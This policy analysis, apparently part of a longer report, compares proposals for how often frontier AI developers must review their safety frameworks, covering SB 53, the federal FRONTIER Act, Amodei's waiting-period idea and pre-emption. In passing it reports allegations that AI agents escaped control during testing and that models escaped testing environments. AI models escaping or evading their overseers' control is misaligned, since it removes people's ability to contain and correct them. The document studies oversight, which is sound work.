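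On its front page, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* presents the suit as a case under the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its own internal policies and lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The court has yet to rule on these allegations. Bonta's choice of laws suggests that broad, older statutes may be more useful to a state than SB 53's short list of penalties, at least when the harm comes from testing inside a company.

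The complaint also alleges that Bonta's office had trouble getting information from OpenAI, which answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If a state has this much trouble investigating a public cyberattack, it may find it even harder to learn what happened in an internal review that left no record.

Four days before Bonta's suit, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Their complaint, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), relies on the same law, and LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they want the companies to halt further development. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits based on violations of their frontier AI acts. In California, only the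 attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, but the act does not expressly rule out private lawsuits, so a private group might try to use the Unfair Competition Law against a company that skipped its review. The group would have to show that it lost money or property as a result, which would be difficult if the company had done nothing else wrong.

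## Proposals for other review schedules

None of the main proposals from 2026 would abolish the annual review, and only one, the federal *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets out how it should work. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. The other proposals concern outside testing, regular risk reports or limits on how soon a new model can help build its successor.

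California published its recommendations, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November, and *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises them. Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief executive outlined five principles for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The Decoder describes Anthropic's own policy framework. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, is mainly about how to implement SB 53.

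| Proposal | Review of the framework | Other checks | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Yearly, by the company; an outsider also assesses the largest developers' frameworks at least every six months | Extra assessments after incidents or major changes | Overrides state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting |
| California's recommendations | No interval in the official summary | Independent testing during training, development and deployment | Would strengthen California's own law |
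| Amodei's principles | Not among the five | Risk assessment whenever training or internal use starts; a waiting period | Mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas |
| Anthropic's policy framework | No interval reported | Risk report at least every six months | Override only by a federal regime at least as strict |
| Carnegie report | No new interval in its summary | Better information on incidents; more capacity for outside assessment | None |

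OpenAI has also backed stronger rules in California, including bills on independent safety assessments and on standards for AI auditors. Governor Newsom has since signed two bills that fit this description, SB 813 and AB 1405. As his office describes them, neither changes the annual review.

### Shorter fixed intervals

The FRONTIER Act would keep the company's own review at once a year, in wording close to California's but with two differences. First, the review is due at least annually "after" the developer publishes its framework, which gives the period a starting point and makes the twelve-month reading easier to defend. Second, the developer must then update the framework "if such developer determines appropriate". This leaves the decision to the company, which California's wording does not clearly do, and a court would have little room to overrule a company that decided to change nothing.

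The bill allows a penalty of up to $1 million for any violation of its section on frameworks and counts each day as a separate violation, so a company whose review was 30 days late could be fined up to $30 million. The state laws list no penalty for failing to do the review on time.

The six-month interval applies to an outside assessment of "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in gross revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. Each must hire a federally licensed assessor, called an independent verification organisation, to judge whether its framework is adequate. The Illinois audit covers only compliance. The assessor decides how often to report, but must do so at least every six months, and sends each report to the company and a new Under Secretary of Commerce at the same time. The company then has 14 days to tell the assessor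 what it will change and 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The bill's standard for these assessments is that safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent assessors could agree on every test result and still disagree about that balance if one expects the model to speed up drug research and the other does not.

Anthropic's policy framework would require a risk report at least every six months, the same maximum interval Anthropic sets for its own reports. Risk reports cover models, so a company could publish one on time without reconsidering its thresholds.

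More frequent reviews take more staff time. Suppose a full review occupies ten specialists for three weeks. One review a year would take 30 person-weeks and four would take 120, the equivalent of two to three full-time jobs. A company with revenue above $500 million can afford that. The harder problem is that the same ten people may also run the safety tests before each release, and quarterly reviews would take them away from that work for twelve weeks a year.

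Frequent reviews can also become routine. A team that found nothing wrong in March will probably start its June review from the March document, and by December it may be changing little more than the date. Splitting the work could limit this. Every quarter, staff could check a few things that tend to go wrong unnoticed, such as whether the filters are running on every platform and whether the tests the company promised exist. The full review of thresholds and methods could stay yearly. This would take much less work than four full reviews, and it would catch many of the faults that don't trigger an alert.

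### Reviews after an event

The state laws let each company write its own triggers for an early review. The FRONTIER Act would keep that arrangement and add two triggers that the company does not control.

The Under Secretary could order a new assessment of a very large developer at any time, for instance after a critical safety incident. The bill defines such incidents more broadly than the states do. They would include any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control of a model, even if nobody was hurt. A theft of weights could therefore prompt an assessment, although California might not require the developer to report it.

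The assessor provides the other trigger. If it concludes on 1 March that a model's new capabilities have invalidated its last favourable finding, it must report this by 8 March. The company must reply by 15 March, and the assessor must give its opinion of the reply by 22 March. By 29 March the company must tell the Under Secretary what it is doing about the problem, including any revisions to its framework. The EU code has no comparable deadline for finishing an early assessment. The weak point in the bill's schedule is that it sets no limit on how long the assessor may take to reach its initial conclusion.

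Amodei's proposal would instead require a company to assess the risks every time it started to train a frontier model or use one internally, according to *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay (Parekh, 2026). These assessments would come earlier than the state laws' reports, which are tied to a model's release, and would cover models that never reach the public. But each assessment would apply the existing rules, including any outdated tests, to one model. Legislators could fix this with a short addition requiring each assessment to identify any test or threshold that no longer worked.

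Letting companies define their own review triggers is convenient because they know their models best, but they can also change the triggers. Anthropic's August risk report lists changes since the previous report to two capability thresholds and to the rules on which dates a report covers. Anthropic may have had a good reason for each change, but outsiders cannot rely much on triggers that the company controls. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks, which must cover the criteria for updates. A regulation could, for example, require every framework to include a review whenever outsiders defeat a major safeguard.

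Fixed triggers also have drawbacks. Legislators can list only the events they have thought of, and a broad phrase such as "significant changes in risk" can lead to disputes over what counts as significant. A strict trigger can also discourage companies from looking for problems. If every newly discovered way around a filter forced a full review, a company would have a reason to pay fewer people to look for such flaws.

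More reviews also give companies more chances to relax a rule just before it applies. The FRONTIER Act would do little to prevent this. As under the state laws, a company could use a weaker threshold for up to 30 days before justifying it, though the federal minimum requirements would limit how much the company could weaken it. The bill would also require the Under Secretary to define by regulation which changes are material, which the states initially leave to each company.

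### Waiting before a new model helps build the next

Amodei proposes a waiting period before a company can use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that he recommended 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic has adopted 14. In the 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable, but can still use it for safety and security work.

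Amodei had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies should slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. The waiting period is a specific way to do that, since it would keep companies from using a new model to speed up work on its successor before anyone had studied the new model properly.

The proposal would give a company time to review its framework when the rules are most likely to be out of date, whereas a yearly review would fall at that time only by chance. The proposal does not require the company to carry out a review during the wait.

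It is less clear whether the time would be enough. METR published its two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report 97 and 113 days after the report's cut-off date for models. Anthropic spent some of that time writing the report, so the reviews themselves took less. Evaluators already working inside the company might finish a similar review within 90 days but would be very unlikely to finish one within 14.

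A longer wait would also slow a company down more. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 69 days after Fable 5.1. If a 90-day wait had started on the earlier release date, Fable 5.1 could not have contributed to the capabilities of Fable 5.2. In practice the wait would start earlier, when training ended, and researchers could have kept using older models. Still, a company that waited 90 days while its competitors waited 14 would fall somewhat behind with every generation. According to Parekh, Amodei has remarked that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is a good reason to put the waiting period into law, where it would bind all of them.

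The rule would also need a definition of "significantly more capable". If a law defined it as a gain of five points on some index, a company could train three models in a row, each four points better than the last, and gain twelve points without waiting. Measuring each model against the last one that completed a wait would prevent this, but the choice of index would still matter a lot.

Anthropic has also postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. It moved the start from November to January and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. According to the Straits Times, the company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number is weak evidence of how serious the issues were, but it suggests that a company has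 plenty of useful work to do before it trains a stronger model. A review of its framework could be part of that work.

Anthropic can end these measures at any time, and Parekh notes that Amodei calls them experiments, not permanent commitments. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to the September essay, arguing that the industry should not police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's November principles partly meet this objection because they would let governments or licensed testers block both releases and internal training. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

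California's recommendations include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, which the governor describes as a model designing its own successor without human input. Amodei says models cannot yet do this. A cap based on that definition might therefore have no effect today, whereas a waiting period would already apply to companies whose models do part of the design work.

### Continuous outside oversight

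If outsiders watched a developer all year, the date of any one review would matter less. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, who would work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, as bank supervisors do. Anthropic has begun working with some. An embedded evaluator could have asked in any month which platforms Anthropic's filters were running on, and so could have exposed the eleven-month gap in filtering on its contractors' platforms much sooner. But the evaluator might not have asked, since Anthropic's own staff overlooked those platforms in their February risk report.

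California's recommendations go further because they would also change who writes the rules. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing and verification at every stage from training to deployment. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes the September executive order that led to the recommendations. The order revived parts of SB 1047, including the power to shut down a dangerous model.

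Under that system, a company's review of its own thresholds would become less important and the state's review of its standards more so. The state's standards could go out of date just as company frameworks do, and the official summary gives no schedule for revising them. The FRONTIER Act does set a schedule for revising its federal minimum requirements, also at least once a year. A regulator that must consult the public before changing a rule may struggle to meet even that schedule.

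Continuous oversight also needs qualified people, and finding them could delay the first reports under the bill. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules. Very large developers then have a year from the day a licensed assessor with spare capacity first exists, so the duty would never begin if nobody qualified for a licence. The first six-monthly report can come six months after that year ends, which could be about two years after the bill became law, or later if licensing was slow.

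Assessors might also lack independence, because developers would choose their own under the bill, which gives assessors an interest in being easy to work with. Anthropic's policy framework proposes a system to rate evaluators and assign them to companies, so that a company could not shop for the most lenient one. The FRONTIER Act relies more on the threat of losing a licence, for example if an assessor fails to identify inadequate safeguards. It also protects licensed assessors from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for deaths and serious injuries that they cause through wilful misconduct. This might persuade more firms to enter the market, but it removes one reason for them to be careful.

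### The case for light disclosure rules

Some commentators would leave the schedule alone. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53 as a limited disclosure law and argues that its value will depend on how the state carries it out and whether California keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date. The legislature knew it was choosing a mild approach. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047.

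There are good arguments for this position. A rule that requires a company to publish its methods can last longer than a rule that prescribes them, because the company can change its methods without waiting for the legislature. Extra reviews add work without guaranteeing better judgement. There is also hardly any evidence yet on how well yearly reviews work, since the first California deadline has not passed. Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and the federal government could use California's experience for that purpose. On that view, legislators should see at least one round of reviews before they change the schedule.

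The present laws will produce very little evidence about reviews that lead to no changes, so supporters of disclosure have good reason to favour adding a public version of the short yearly statement that New York's new office could already require. This would cost almost nothing, and it would not change how any company must manage its risks.

Newsom's position has changed. In his 2024 veto message for SB 1047, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, he wrote that any effective framework for regulating AI "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". Opponents of detailed rules can cite that sentence, and so can opponents of a fixed yearly review date. Americans for Responsible Innovation quote his later remark that SB 53 "does a little, not enough". By November 2026 he was recommending mandatory standards and outside testing, after dozens of incidents in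 which AI models had escaped from testing environments.

### Whether federal law would replace the state laws

The FRONTIER Act would prevent states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about disclosure of catastrophic risk information, outside audits, or incident reporting. This ban would probably displace most of the three state laws, including the Illinois audit requirement.

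The annual review might survive in theory, but the arguments for its survival look weak. States could argue that it requires a company to examine a document, which is not obviously disclosure, an outside audit or an incident report, or that obligations already in force are not "new". But the company would by then be publishing the framework under federal law, and a court could easily treat the duties to publish and review it as inseparable. If the state duty did survive, the company would owe a federal and a state review of the same document, and one careful review a year would normally satisfy both.

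For the annual review alone, the exchange would have advantages. Companies would get a clearer starting date and could face a penalty for missing the review, and the largest would also have their frameworks assessed every six months. But states could no longer experiment in the three areas, and only Congress could shorten the federal interval if it proved too long.

Amodei opposes a broad federal override of state AI rules. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his view that a federal bill should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees, and would accept at most a very narrow override of state rules on frontier models. Anthropic, in its policy framework, is a little more open to an override, provided that the federal regime is at least as strict. Newsom's position is similar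 to Amodei's. *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that he asked Congress and President Trump to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum.

The bill also has little time left. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### How the present laws could change

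Each state reviews its own law every year, and California's review is the narrowest. From 1 January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update three definitions, which the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) lists as "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department could recommend a higher computing threshold, for example, but its mandate does not cover how often companies review their frameworks.

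According to the Future of Privacy Forum, earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the attorney general change the definitions by regulation. Under the enacted law, the department can only advise the legislature, so changing the review interval in California requires a new statute.

New York and Illinois have broader reviews of their laws that start later. New York's yearly report, due from 2028, and Illinois's, due from 2029, can recommend changes to any part of the law. Either could propose a shorter interval between framework reviews, a list of events that trigger one, or a public statement after each. New York could act sooner, because its new office can already make rules under the act. Illinois's first report will arrive a day after the first yearly framework review is due, too early to draw much from it.

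California may still move first. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on Newsom's recommendations when he takes office in January. The first annual reviews under SB 53 will be due only days earlier. Companies do not have to report these reviews, so legislators will have to ask for the results if they want them.
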